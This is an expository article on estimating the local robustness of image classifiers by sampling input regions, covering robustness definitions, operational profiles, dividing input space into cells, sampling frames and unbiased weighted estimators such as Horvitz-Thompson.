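# Estimating local robustness from a limited sample of input regions

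## What local robustness testing estimates, and why it needs sampling

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It is locally robust around an input if its answer stays the same, or stays correct, when that input changes slightly. Engineers test for this property because neural networks often lack it. An attacker can usually compute an alteration that changes the network's answer but is too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Each test covers only one small neighbourhood of inputs, and there are far more neighbourhoods than anyone could test. Evaluators therefore test some and infer the results for the rest, which makes robustness assessment a problem of survey sampling, the branch of statistics that deals with learning about a population from part of it.

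### Robustness in one region

Suppose a network that reads road signs correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign. All the pictures that differ from this photograph by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps in each colour value of each pixel form a region, and the photograph at its centre is the seed. To a person, every picture in the region shows the same stop sign. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, under which a classifier is robust at a seed, for a chosen radius, if it gives every input within that radius the same label as the seed. Even for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, the region contains up to 17^3072 pictures, a number with 3,780 digits. That is too many to check one by one, so testing even a single region requires an indirect procedure, here called a local check, which can be an attack, a formal proof or random sampling.

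An evaluator can ask two different questions about the region. The worst-case question is whether it contains any failure. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, groups this with the closely related questions of how large the radius can grow before a failure appears and which input in the region produces the largest error. The probabilistic question is how often the network fails on an input drawn at random from the region.

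The probabilistic version goes back to *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018). Webb and colleagues saw two problems with the yes-or-no answer. Once someone finds a failure, the answer is "no", however fragile the network is. Where no failure exists, proving so took too much computation to scale to the networks people wanted to use. Their example was a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving vehicle. Almost certainly nobody can train one that is perfectly robust, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe to deploy, and a failure probability below some acceptable level is enough for that decision. A probability of exactly zero corresponds to passing the worst-case test.

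This argument works for sensor noise but much less well for deliberate attacks. Adversarial changes take little computation to find but, as Brau and colleagues point out, rarely occur by chance unless they are fairly large. A failure probability of one in a billion hardly matters if the only threat is a dirty lens, but it is little assurance against an attacker, who does not search at random.

The second choice is whether to test for a stable answer or a correct one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a classifier robust at an input if its answer stays the same throughout the region, and astute if that answer is also the true label. A classifier that answers "dog" to every input is robust everywhere but almost useless. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, make the same distinction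 using the terms "prediction change" and "corrupted instance". They add a stricter variant that compares each answer with the true label of the altered picture. That label is usually unavailable, so in practice the seed's label is used instead.

The substitution is fairly safe, at least for standard image datasets, because a region of the usual size is unlikely to reach from one class into another. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues found that the two closest training images with different labels were 0.737 apart, measured by the pixel that differs most on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The usual test radius for MNIST is 0.1. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the closest such pair was 0.212 apart, and the usual radius is 0.031.

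The literature has no single definition of probabilistic robustness. Zhao's 2025 guide defines it by whether the network's answer changes, while *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) defines it against the true label and counts a failure whenever some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. A network that gives the same wrong answer at the seed and everywhere around it gets a perfect score under the first definition and zero under the second. Estimating how reliable a classifier will be in use requires the second definition, under which a region's failure probability is the chance that the network misclassifies a random input from that region.

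### From one region to a population

Some regions matter more than others because their inputs come up more often. A program that reads road signs will process far more speed-limit signs in daylight than stop signs half covered in snow. Software engineers describe this with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a program will receive in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines the profile as a probability density over the whole input space. Adding up the density inside a region gives the region's weight, the chance that the next input falls there. Estimating the profile is itself a hard problem, but for now we assume the weights are known.

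With weights in hand, an evaluator can aim at either of two summary numbers.

The average failure probability is Σ *wᵢpᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is the weight of region *i* and *pᵢ* is its failure probability. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) built their method on this sum in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They divided the whole input space into non-overlapping regions, called cells, so the sum is the chance that the classifier gets the next input wrong.

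The non-robust share is the total weight of the non-robust regions. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) uses an early version of this target, requiring a network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over its inputs. An evaluator can count a region as non-robust if it contains even one misclassified input or, more leniently, only if its failure probability exceeds a threshold such as 1%.

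The threshold can greatly change the share of inputs that count as non-robust. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models under both random noise and attack. One of them, a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, had a failure probability of 1% or less on about 90% of the pictures it classified correctly, under uniform noise of radius 0.03. AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, reduced the same network's accuracy to 0%. Its non-robust share is therefore about 10% on the lenient definition and 100% on the strict one.

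The two targets can also rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Suppose model A fails on one input in a thousand in every region, while model B fails on every input in 5% of the regions (by weight) and on none elsewhere. A has an average failure probability of 0.1% and a strict non-robust share of 100%. For B, both are 5%. Which model is better depends on how the inputs are chosen.

The same reversal occurs in real networks. Wang and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on noisy images and another on adversarial examples, then tested both at the same radius. Under random noise, the noise-trained network was right 92.4% of the time and the adversarially trained one 88.1%. Under attack, the noise-trained network was right 0.2% of the time and the adversarially trained one 40.1%. In their medical example, a network could resist every attack on 80% of patients' scans but often misread the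 other 20% because of ordinary equipment noise. A network that withstands 95% of random disturbances overall would misdiagnose fewer people, even if an attacker could fool it on many more scans.

Nearly all of the gap between the two CIFAR-10 networks under noise was already present on clean pictures, where they scored 92.2% and 88.1%. PRBench removes this effect by testing noise only on pictures that a model classifies correctly without it. On that basis, the ordinary network keeps 97.6% of its right answers and a network trained on adversarial examples keeps 99.6%, so adversarial training does better under noise as well as under attack. Counting misclassified pictures as failures puts the ordinary network ahead under noise again, by roughly 92.6% to 83.5%. A narrow reversal remains even when those pictures are excluded. AT-PR, a training method designed for random noise, beats an adversarial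 method called CLP under noise (99.68% against 99.53%) but loses to it under attack (44.0% against 49.1%). Interpreting a robustness score therefore requires knowing which target it estimates and which inputs it leaves out.

### Why nobody tests every region

Exhaustive testing is easy in two dimensions. Zhao and colleagues studied an artificial problem whose inputs are points in a unit square. They divided each side into 250 parts, which gives 62,500 cells. At their reported 0.04 seconds per cell, testing the whole square takes about 42 minutes.

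An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so its input space has 784 dimensions. Halving each pixel's brightness range gives 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. This is about the coarsest division that still keeps differently labelled training digits in separate cells. At the usual radius of 0.1, each cell is 0.2 wide, so each pixel's range needs five intervals and the count rises to 5^784, or about 10^548. Both counts far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80, so faster computers would not make it feasible to test every cell.

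Most of those cells contain no recognisable digit. Dong and colleagues expect most to stay empty however much data an operator collects, because only a small share correspond to physically plausible pictures. That reduces the number of cells that matter but does not identify them. Zhao and colleagues note that compressing the pictures into fewer dimensions makes the profile easier to learn but leaves the number of cells to test unchanged, since robustness is about changes to the pixels. For pictures, Dong and colleagues settled for checking a limited number of randomly selected regions and averaging the results.

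In 2021, Zhao and colleagues listed five unsolved difficulties, one of which was how to sample small regions from a large population in a high-dimensional space to test robustness efficiently and without bias. Zhao's workshop slides from that September, *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, added a third requirement, that the sampling be "uncertainty informed", meaning that the estimate should come with a statement of how far off it might be.

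### Bias, variance and standard error

A made-up population of 10,000 regions can illustrate the exact statistical meanings of "unbiased" and "efficient". All the regions are equally likely under the operational profile. They fall into three groups according to the network's margin at the seed, which is the gap between the scores of its top two classes. A small margin suggests that the network was close to giving a different answer.

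| Margin at the seed | Regions | Non-robust | Number non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 8,000 | 2% | 160 |
| Medium | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| Small | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 7.6% | 760 |

The true share of non-robust regions is 7.6%. The evaluator does not know this and can run only 400 local checks. We assume for simplicity that each check classifies its region correctly.

The evaluator draws 400 regions at random, each with the same chance of selection, and reports the fraction that are non-robust. One sample might contain 25 non-robust regions, giving an estimate of 6.25%, while another might contain 37, giving 9.25%. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimate is exactly 7.6%.

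Bias is the difference between that long-run average and the truth. Here it is zero, so the estimate is unbiased, although any single estimate can still differ from the truth. Variance measures how much the estimates scatter, as the average squared distance between an estimate and the long-run average. The standard error is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the estimate. For a simple random sample it is close to √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true share and *n* the number of checks. With *p* = 0.076 and *n* = 400, this is about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth, so between about 5% and 10%. One sampling method is more efficient than another if it achieves a smaller standard error with the same amount of computation.

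The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Running four times as many checks cuts the standard error roughly in half, but it doesn't reduce the bias if the evaluator still chooses regions in the same skewed way.

Suppose an evaluator works from a convenient collection of clear, typical pictures that happens to miss the 500 small-margin regions. The evaluator has the budget to test all the other 9,500 and finds that 460 of them, or 4.8%, are non-robust. This estimate has no sampling error and covers 95% of the population, but it is still 2.8 points too low. A random sample of 400 would usually come closer.

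A deliberately hard test set overestimates the failure rate. Testing all 2,000 regions with medium or small margins finds 600 failures, a rate of 30%, which is about four times the true rate. Such a set may still be right for what Dong and colleagues call debug testing, which aims to find as many failures as possible so that someone can fix them. They distinguish this from assessment testing, which aims to estimate how often failures occur. A good debugging set concentrates on weak spots, so its raw failure rate is a poor estimate for the population.

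Ordinary benchmark data can be unintentionally skewed too. Developers normally balance the classes in their training data because they want the model to perform well on all of them, but classes are rarely so balanced in real use. Zhao and colleagues show how much the wrong weights can change an estimate. They compressed each MNIST digit to eight numbers, divided the compressed space into cells and tested the 170,000 cells with the highest profile weight. The plain average of the cells' failure probabilities was 10.7%, while weighting the same results by the profile gave 3.7%. Testing more cells would not reconcile the two, because the plain average estimates how often the classifier would fail if all the tested cells were equally common. The 3.7% is also biased, because it leaves out every cell below the cut-off. On CIFAR-10, where the estimated profile was much flatter, the same two calculations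 gave 23.8% and 23.4%.

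## How the input space is divided into regions and listed

An evaluator who tests by region needs a list of regions, a true label for each one and an estimate of how often its inputs occur in use. Zhao and colleagues got all three by dividing the input space into cells, and Dong and colleagues later adapted the method to images. Both groups explain it using the artificial problem from a public Siemens Mobility challenge, in which the inputs are points in a unit square. Each point has one of two labels, which could stand for a red and a green traffic light. The task is to find an upper limit on the chance that a classifier mislabels the next random point.

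### Choosing the cell size

Each cell must be small enough that all inputs in it should have the same label. The method relies on what Yang and colleagues call *r*-separation, which means that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. Zhao and colleagues searched the data for the closest points with different labels and estimated *r* at 0.004013. They then chose square cells with sides of 0.004, which gives a 250 by 250 grid. Two points in the same cell differ by at most 0.004 in either coordinate, so no cell can contain training points with different labels.

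For images, Dong and colleagues set *r* to 0.369 on MNIST and 0.106 on CIFAR-10, half the smallest distances that Yang and colleagues measured. They tested regions with radii of 0.300 and 0.100, about three times the usual ones, so their failure probabilities cannot be compared with results at the usual radii.

An estimate of *r* from data tends to be too large, because more data can only reveal closer pairs. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements cannot establish *r* for the whole distribution, since very close pairs may be too rare to appear in a test set. A labelling error can make the estimate too small. SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, contained the same picture twice with different labels, which would make *r* zero. After Yang and colleagues removed this pair and one very noisy picture from the 73,257 examples, the smallest distance was 0.094.

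Some datasets have no usable *r*. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found that in five of thirteen datasets, examples with nearly identical features had different labels. In the worst case, 32% of the examples would have to be removed to separate the classes. Most of these datasets had features reduced to two possible values, which makes them very different from photographs. For images, Dong and colleagues recommend re-estimating *r* as labelled data arrive and redrawing the cells if it changes much.

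### Giving each cell a true label

A normal cell contains labelled data and takes their label. This is safe if the estimate of *r* is good enough that every other input in the cell belongs to the same class.

An empty cell contains no data to give it a label, so the evaluator runs the classifier on random points from the cell and treats its most common answer as the truth. Dong and colleagues justify this by assuming that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. That is enough to make the majority answer correct when there are two classes, but not when there are ten. With ten classes, a classifier that is right on 30% of a cell and gives one particular wrong answer on 60% easily beats guessing, but the evaluator takes the wrong answer as the truth and records a failure probability of 40% when the true one is 70%. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout a cell,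 the recorded failure probability is zero.

Copying the label of the nearest known example would avoid this circularity but can give the wrong label. An example can lie closer to a member of another class than to any member of its own (*Adversarial Feature Alignment*, 2024).

A cross-boundary cell contains data with different labels. None exist at first, but new data can create them if the estimate of *r* was too large. The method sets the failure probability of these cells to 1, which can only overstate the failure rate. The overstatement stays small as long as such cells are rare.

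Once a cell has a label, the evaluator estimates its failure probability from random points, assuming that operational inputs are spread evenly within the cell.

The voting rule may explain why the published weighted sums over all cells are lower than the ordinary test errors. The two estimate the same thing if the test data follow the operational profile. Yet the test error is 1.8% and the weighted sum 0.49% in the example, 8.0% and 0.83% on a second artificial dataset with sparse training data, and 0.79% and 0.52% on a third with dense data. Dong and colleagues attribute the low weighted sums to the robustness of the classifiers. But the gap is widest where data are sparse, as one would expect if voting hides errors in empty cells.

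### Estimating how often each cell comes up

The cells also need operational weights. Zhao and colleagues estimate them by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every recorded input and adds the bumps together. In one dimension, the estimated density at a point *x* is

Op(*x*) = (1/*nh*) Σⱼ *K*((*x* − *X*ⱼ)/*h*),

where *X*₁ to *X*ₙ are the recorded inputs, *K* is the shape of the bump (here a bell curve) and the bandwidth *h* is its width. In *d* dimensions, with the same bandwidth in each, the divisor becomes *nh*^*d*. A cell's weight is roughly the density at its centre times its area, 0.000016 in the example. The recorded inputs must themselves be a random sample from the operational profile.

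An automatic search set the bandwidth at 0.2, which is 50 times the width of a cell. The resulting estimate is too smooth to show a busy spot only a few cells across. Some of the weight from bumps near the edge also falls outside the square, so the cell weights add up to less than one unless the evaluator rescales them.

To measure the uncertainty of the weights, Zhao and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw *n* inputs with replacement from the *n* recorded ones, refit the density and repeat this *B* times. The variance at *x* is then

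σ²(*x*) = (1/(*B* − 1)) Σ_b (Op_b(*x*) − μ(*x*))²,

where Op_b is the *b*-th refitted density and μ is the average of all *B*. Multiplying by the square of the cell's area gives the variance of its weight. This shows how much the weight would change with another sample of the same kind. It cannot reveal an overly wide bandwidth or unrepresentative data, because every refit shares those faults.

The method calculates the variance of the final weighted sum by treating all the cell estimates as independent, which Dong and colleagues concede is hard to justify. Neighbouring cells get their weights from the same bumps, so their errors are correlated. The published bound of 0.490% also appears to contain an error. It adds 1.96 times the listed variance to the estimate of 0.489%, but the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give a bound of about 0.9%.

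No bandwidth works for kernel density estimation in high dimensions. A narrow kernel leaves almost every cell with no data nearby, and a wide one gives all cells nearly the same weight. A kernel 0.4 wide in each direction covers 16% of the unit square, but only 0.01% of a ten-dimensional unit cube and about 10^−312 of the 784-dimensional space of MNIST digits. To cover 16% of that space, the kernel would have to span 99.8% of every pixel's brightness range.

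Other estimators have similar trouble. According to *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025), most of them fail in high dimensions, and there is no simple way to get a density from the neural networks that generate realistic data. It is also often hard to work out how error in a density estimate affects the final result, which *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives as the main limitation of its method.

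A coarser division avoids the problem. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on teams of language-model agents, the assessor sorts tasks into a few groups of similar difficulty and counts how often each group appears in a usage log. The assessor treats prior belief as *s* extra tasks without specifying their groups. If *m* of *M* logged tasks fall in a group, the group's weight lies between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*). With 3 tasks out of 100 and *s* = 2, the range is 2.9% to 4.9%. The assessor can weight a few broad groups of inputs this way, but not individual small cells.

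Logs are also imperfect. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that they may contain few examples of important kinds of task, that recorded feedback may be selective, and that a public dataset is only a proxy for actual use. It cites an accuracy test in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Overall accuracy would be about 84% if four in five of users' questions resembled the first set, but about 62% if four in five resembled the second. Overall robustness depends on the mix of inputs in the same way.

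### Lists that stand in for the full set of cells

An image space has too many cells to list, so evaluators draw regions from a sampling frame, a shorter list or a generator that stands in for the population. The frame's undercoverage is the set of operational inputs it can never supply.

The simplest frame consists of a ball around each recorded input. Nearly all new inputs fall outside these balls, since a new photograph rarely matches an old one to within 8 brightness steps at every pixel. If the recorded inputs are a random sample from the operational profile, the balls are a random sample of all possible balls, and the missing ones only add sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. Inputs that the collection process could not have captured can bias the estimate. For example, if a car fleet recorded road signs only from May to September, none of the recorded signs has snow on it.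 The estimate then leaves out snow and will understate failures if the classifier does poorly on snowy signs.

Using training data as seeds is riskier still, because the network has already learned those pictures. One of Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 1.9% of its training pictures and 8.5% of its test pictures. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 0.13% and 16.3%. These error rates are for unaltered pictures and don't measure robustness, but they mean that a ball around a training picture is more likely to have a correctly classified centre than a ball around a test picture.

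Dong and colleagues built their frame with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses a picture into a few numbers and the other turns them back into a picture. They compressed MNIST digits to 8 numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures to 16, then used kernel density estimation in the compressed space, where it is more practical. They gave each compressed example a weight and decoded it into a clean picture. Each entry in the frame is a ball around one of these decoded pictures in pixel space.

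This frame contains only pictures that the decoder can produce. In a case study with a simulated underwater robot, Dong and colleagues compressed pictures from 196,608 numbers (256 × 256 pixels in three colours) to 8. The decoded pictures kept the main features of the objects but blurred the background. This can make the robustness estimate too high, because decoding may remove clutter that would have confused the classifier, or too low, because it may add blur that the robot's camera would never produce. The researchers also removed pictures with more than one labelled object before setting the size of the regions. If the frame uses the same filtered data, it contains no scene with a pipe next to an oil barrel, which an inspection robot could well encounter.

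A generator can supply unlimited new seeds. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a probabilistic program that generates handwritten characters in 50 classes, building each one through a series of random choices fitted to real examples. From 800 generated characters, they estimated that for about 95% of the program's output, random noise had at most a one in 100,000 chance of changing the network's answer.

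Li and colleagues want a generator that stays well away from the true boundaries between classes, so that each region has one correct label and a perfect score is possible. The frame therefore deliberately omits hurried handwriting that falls between two characters, and if failures are concentrated there, the estimate is too low. Leaving out characters that no person could read is defensible, since they have no correct answer, but such a generator may also leave out untidy characters that people can still read. The evaluator also has to choose a class for each draw, so the frequency of each class must come from another source.

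Filtering the generator's output also excludes part of the input space. One comparison in *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses 400 generated pictures that two image classifiers labelled identically before any disturbance. The shared label serves as the reference, which avoids human labelling. But the filter discards every picture on which the classifiers disagree, and those are probably close to a class boundary, where a small change is most likely to alter the answer.

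### Why more sampling cannot fill a gap

Suppose a frame omits a fraction *W* of the operational weight. Let *p*_in be the average failure probability inside the frame and *p*_out the average outside it. A random sample from the frame gives an unbiased estimate of *p*_in, but the true value for the population is (1 − *W*)*p*_in + *Wp*_out. The estimate therefore has a bias of *W*(*p*_in − *p*_out), which does not depend on sample size.

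The same formula holds for the non-robust share. In the made-up population, the clear-picture collection missed 5% of the regions, and 60% of those were non-robust. The formula gives 0.05 × (4.8 − 60), or about −2.8 points, which accounts for the collection's shortfall.

Weighting also cannot correct for a region that has no chance of selection, because there is never a result from that region to weight. It corrects for regions that are rarely selected by counting their results more heavily when they are.

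An evaluator who knows *W* can assume the worst about the missing part. In the made-up population, the true share would then lie between 4.6% (no missing region is non-robust) and 9.6% (all of them are). Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest ranking cells by weight, testing the heaviest until they cover, say, 99% of the total, and assigning the rest a failure probability of 1. This adds one percentage point to the upper limit, about twice the 0.49% estimate in their two-dimensional example.

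For decoded pictures and generators, *W* is usually unknown. An evaluator can collect new operational inputs and count how many the frame could have produced, but this doesn't detect inputs missing from both the frame and the new collection. Guarantees that allow for a mismatch between the sampled and true distributions also need a limit on the size of that mismatch.

### How the definition of a region changes the result

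Even with a complete list of regions, the robustness estimate depends on the size of each region and the distribution of inputs inside it. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one CIFAR-10 network at three radii, using only images that it classified correctly without perturbation. They compared uniform random noise, a noise distribution trained to cause failures, and a direct attack.

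| Inputs tested in each region | Radius of 4 brightness steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, failure rate | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Noise trained to cause failures, failure rate | 3.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% |
| Attack, share of pictures with a failure | 65.1% | 93.7% | 99.95% |

At 16 steps, replacing uniform noise with the bell-shaped Gaussian or the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution raised the failure rate from about 3% to almost 5%. The choice of noise can also change which network looks better. Under uniform noise this network, a ResNet18, failed less often than a larger ResNet50 (2.8% against 5.1%), but under trained noise it failed more often (23.7% against 13.2%). Some of that reversal comes from the search for noise that causes failures. ResNet18's failure rate fell to 13.6% when a different network supplied the image features that guide the search. Trained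 noise is a harder test than a fixed distribution, but it does not guarantee the worst case.

Since no single radius is correct for every use, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting a robustness–perturbation curve, which plots the share of inputs that stay correctly classified as the allowed change grows.

Balls can overlap, unlike cells, so averaging over balls can count the same input twice. Suppose two balls each hold 10% of the operational weight, with half of each ball's weight in the overlap, and every input in the overlap fails while every other input is safe. Together the balls cover 15% of the weight, and a third of that fails, but the average of their failure probabilities is 50% because each ball's is 50%. At the usual radii, standard pictures from different classes are too far apart for their balls to overlap, but the balls around near-duplicates within a class can.

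Using balls also slightly changes what is being estimated. If the seeds follow the operational profile, the average over balls estimates how often the classifier fails on operational inputs with extra noise added. If the recorded inputs already contain ordinary camera noise, the estimate includes that noise twice.

### Realistic and combined changes

A ball of pixel noise contains few of the changes that a real road sign undergoes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead defines regions with a generative model *G*(*x*, *z*), where *x* is a picture and *z* controls a natural change. Varying *z* while keeping a picture of a street sign fixed produces the same sign under more or less snow. *Interpretable but Fragile?* applies noise to a generator's compressed code, or switches yes-or-no concepts in the generator's description of the picture before decoding. These regions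 are more realistic than balls but are limited to what the generator can produce, and a generator trained only on light snow is unlikely to produce a convincing blizzard.

Real conditions also occur in combination. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, applies 19 types of corruption one at a time at five levels of severity, so it cannot capture interactions between them, as *TESTNAV* (2026) points out. A frame based on it therefore omits every combination. Results from robot control suggest how much this omission can matter. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), robot policies succeeded in 69.6% to 99.2% of trials under single disturbances but in only 9.2% to 12.9% under certain combinations of two or three. Independent failures would not explain the drop, because even three disturbances at the lowest single success rate would leave a success rate of about 34% (0.696³).

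The number of combinations grows quickly. With three kinds of disturbance at six severity levels each, counting "none" as a level, there are 216 settings, of which 125 involve all three. On five tasks with pictures and text, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (*TestifAI*, 2026) ran only the settings with at most two disturbances and trained a model on the results to predict the others. In one eighth of the settings, all three disturbances had severity 3 or higher, and the predicted average accuracy for these was off by at most 10.9 percentage points.

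The summary score weights every setting equally, so heavy blur on an overexposed picture counts as much as a barely visible change. Estimating failures in use would again require an operational profile, in this case the frequency of each combination.

Combined changes can also produce pictures that nobody could recognise. Arif and colleagues use a statistic, Kernel Inception Distance, to measure how far altered pictures drift from the originals. Driving scenes with values up to about 0.06 generally looked valid to them. But on CIFAR-10, a recognisable picture and an unrecognisable one could have the same value, so they leave the cut-off to someone who knows the application. With a loose cut-off, errors on meaningless pictures count as failures, while a strict one removes difficult pictures that the classifier will encounter in use.

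## Drawing regions at random and weighting the results

Once an evaluator has a sampling frame, they decide which of its regions to test. They can make some regions much more likely to be selected than others without biasing the estimate, as long as they know every region's inclusion probability and none is zero.

### Why known inclusion probabilities remove bias

The aim is to estimate the average failure probability, Σ *wᵢpᵢ*, from a sample. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if region *i* enters the sample and 0 otherwise, a device that Cornfield (1944) used in *On samples from finite populations* to derive the variance of a sample mean. The operational weights and failure probabilities are fixed numbers, so only *aᵢ* varies from one sample to the next. Its average over repeated samples is the inclusion probability, *πᵢ*. The evaluator divides each tested region's contribution by its inclusion probability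 and adds up the results:

estimate = Σ *aᵢwᵢpᵢ*/*πᵢ*.

Replacing each *aᵢ* by its average gives Σ *πᵢwᵢpᵢ*/*πᵢ*. The inclusion probabilities cancel, leaving Σ *wᵢpᵢ*, the true value. A region with a 1 in 50 chance of selection is missing from 49 samples out of 50, so its result counts 50 times when it does appear. Montaquila and Kalton show in *Sampling from Finite Populations* that 1/*πᵢ* is the only fixed multiplier that makes the estimate unbiased.

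This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, from Horvitz and Thompson's *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952), which dealt with unequal chances of selection. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) use it to estimate the accuracy of image classifiers. The derivation is the same for robustness because it does not depend on what the evaluator measures. For the non-robust share, *pᵢ* becomes 1 for a non-robust region and 0 for a robust one. The local check can have random error, provided the error averages zero. An attack that sometimes misses failures does not meet that condition, so it biases the estimate of the non-robust share downward however carefully the evaluator draws the regions.

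Suppose a population has three regions, A, B and C, with operational weights of 50%, 30% and 20% and failure probabilities of 0%, 10% and 50%. The true weighted average failure probability is 13%, and the evaluator can test only one region.

| Chance of testing A, B, C | Estimate from A | From B | From C | Average over draws | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0% | 9% | 30% | 13% | 12.6 points |
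| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 13% | 19.0 points |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 13% | 7.8 points |

All three rules are right on average, though their standard errors differ a lot. Suppose instead that C is never tested and A and B each have a 50% chance of being drawn. The estimate is 0% if A is drawn and 6% if B is drawn, for an average of 3%. This is 10 points too low because it omits C's contribution, which no reweighting of A and B can recover.

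The inclusion probabilities for a sample of fixed size add up to the sample size, as the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* notes, so raising the probability for one region means lowering it for others. The evaluator also has to know these probabilities, because each region's result is divided by its probability. An engineer who picks 400 "representative" photographs by eye cannot do this, since the probability of picking each one is unknown. Montaquila and Kalton credit a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman with setting out the advantages of random sampling over selection by judgement.

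### Giving every region the same chance

In a simple random sample, every possible set of *n* regions is equally likely, so each of the *N* regions has an inclusion probability of *n*/*N*. In the made-up population of 10,000 equally common regions, 400 checks give each region a 4% chance of being tested, so each tested region represents 25 regions. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is then the fraction of tested regions that are non-robust, and its standard error is the 1.3 percentage points calculated earlier.

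The formula behind that figure applies to drawing with replacement, where the same region can come up more than once. About 8 of the 400 draws would be repeats. Drawing without replacement avoids them and multiplies the variance by roughly 1 − *n*/*N*, according to Kalton, Brick and Lê in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*. Here that factor is 0.96, which lowers the standard error only from 1.32 to 1.30 points. With ten million regions instead of 10,000, it would stay at 1.32. Precision depends on the number of tests and hardly at all on the fraction of the population they cover, so sampling is feasible even in an input space with 10^236 cells.

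A sample can have equal inclusion probabilities without being a simple random sample. Suppose an evaluator samples a 10,000-frame video by starting at a random point among the first 25 frames and taking every 25th frame from there. Each frame has a 4% chance of selection, so the estimate is unbiased. But neighbouring frames never enter the sample together, and the standard error depends on the joint probabilities of pairs as well as the individual probabilities. Montaquila and Kalton note that estimating the variance of such a sample requires some assumption about the data.

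A simple random sample can also give a poor estimate when some regions are much more common in use than others. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 regions hold 90% of the operational weight, the other 9,900 share the remaining 10%, and every region has the same 5% failure probability. A simple random sample of 400 contains four of the 100 common regions on average, but it could easily contain two or six. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 2.8% with two and 7.2% with six. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points even though all the regions are equally robust, because the total weight of the sampled regions varies so much.

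### Drawing regions as often as they occur in use

The evaluator can avoid this problem by drawing regions in proportion to their operational weight. Suppose the evaluator makes *n* draws with replacement, and region *i* has a chance *qᵢ* of coming up on each. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is

(1/*n*) Σ *wᵢpᵢ*/*qᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the draws and a region that comes up twice counts twice. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) write out a version of it for estimating the accuracy of neural networks in *DeepSample*. If *qᵢ* equals *wᵢ*, the two cancel and the estimate is the plain average of the tested regions' failure probabilities. In the example with 100 busy regions, that average is exactly 5% every time.

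The evaluator can draw cells in this way by taking a random input from operation and testing the cell that contains it. By definition, the chance that the input falls in cell *i* is *wᵢ*, so the evaluator does not need to estimate a density or choose a kernel bandwidth. The classifier also does not have to vote on the labels of empty cells, because every cell drawn contains at least one real input that a person can label.

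The variance of the plain average is Σ *wᵢ*(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²/*n*, where *p̄* is the true average failure probability and the sum is over the whole population. For the non-robust share, this gives the same standard error as a simple random sample from equally common regions, no matter how unevenly the weight is spread.

Drawing regions in proportion to use is not always the most efficient choice. It had the largest standard error in the three-region example, because most failures were in the rarest region. Hansen and Hurwitz (1949) gave a method in *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* for finding the chances of drawing each region that minimise the variance at a fixed cost. But the best chances depend on the failure probabilities, which the evaluator does not yet know. Without that information, proportional drawing is a sensible default, and its plain average is easy to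 calculate and explain.

Drawing in proportion to weight without replacement is even more precise, as Hartley and Rao (1962) showed in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement*. The probability of including region *i* is then *nwᵢ*, which cannot exceed 1, so with 400 tests, any region that holds more than 0.25% of the weight must always be included. In the example above, each busy region holds 0.9%, so the evaluator would test all 100, count each at its own weight, and spread the other 300 tests over the quiet regions.

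Guerriero and colleagues also use a method that simplifies such draws. The evaluator randomly splits the frame into *n* groups of equal size and draws one region from each group, with probability proportional to the region's weight. Each result then counts in proportion to the total weight of its group. Guerriero and colleagues expect the gain over drawing with replacement to be small in large populations, where repeats are rare.

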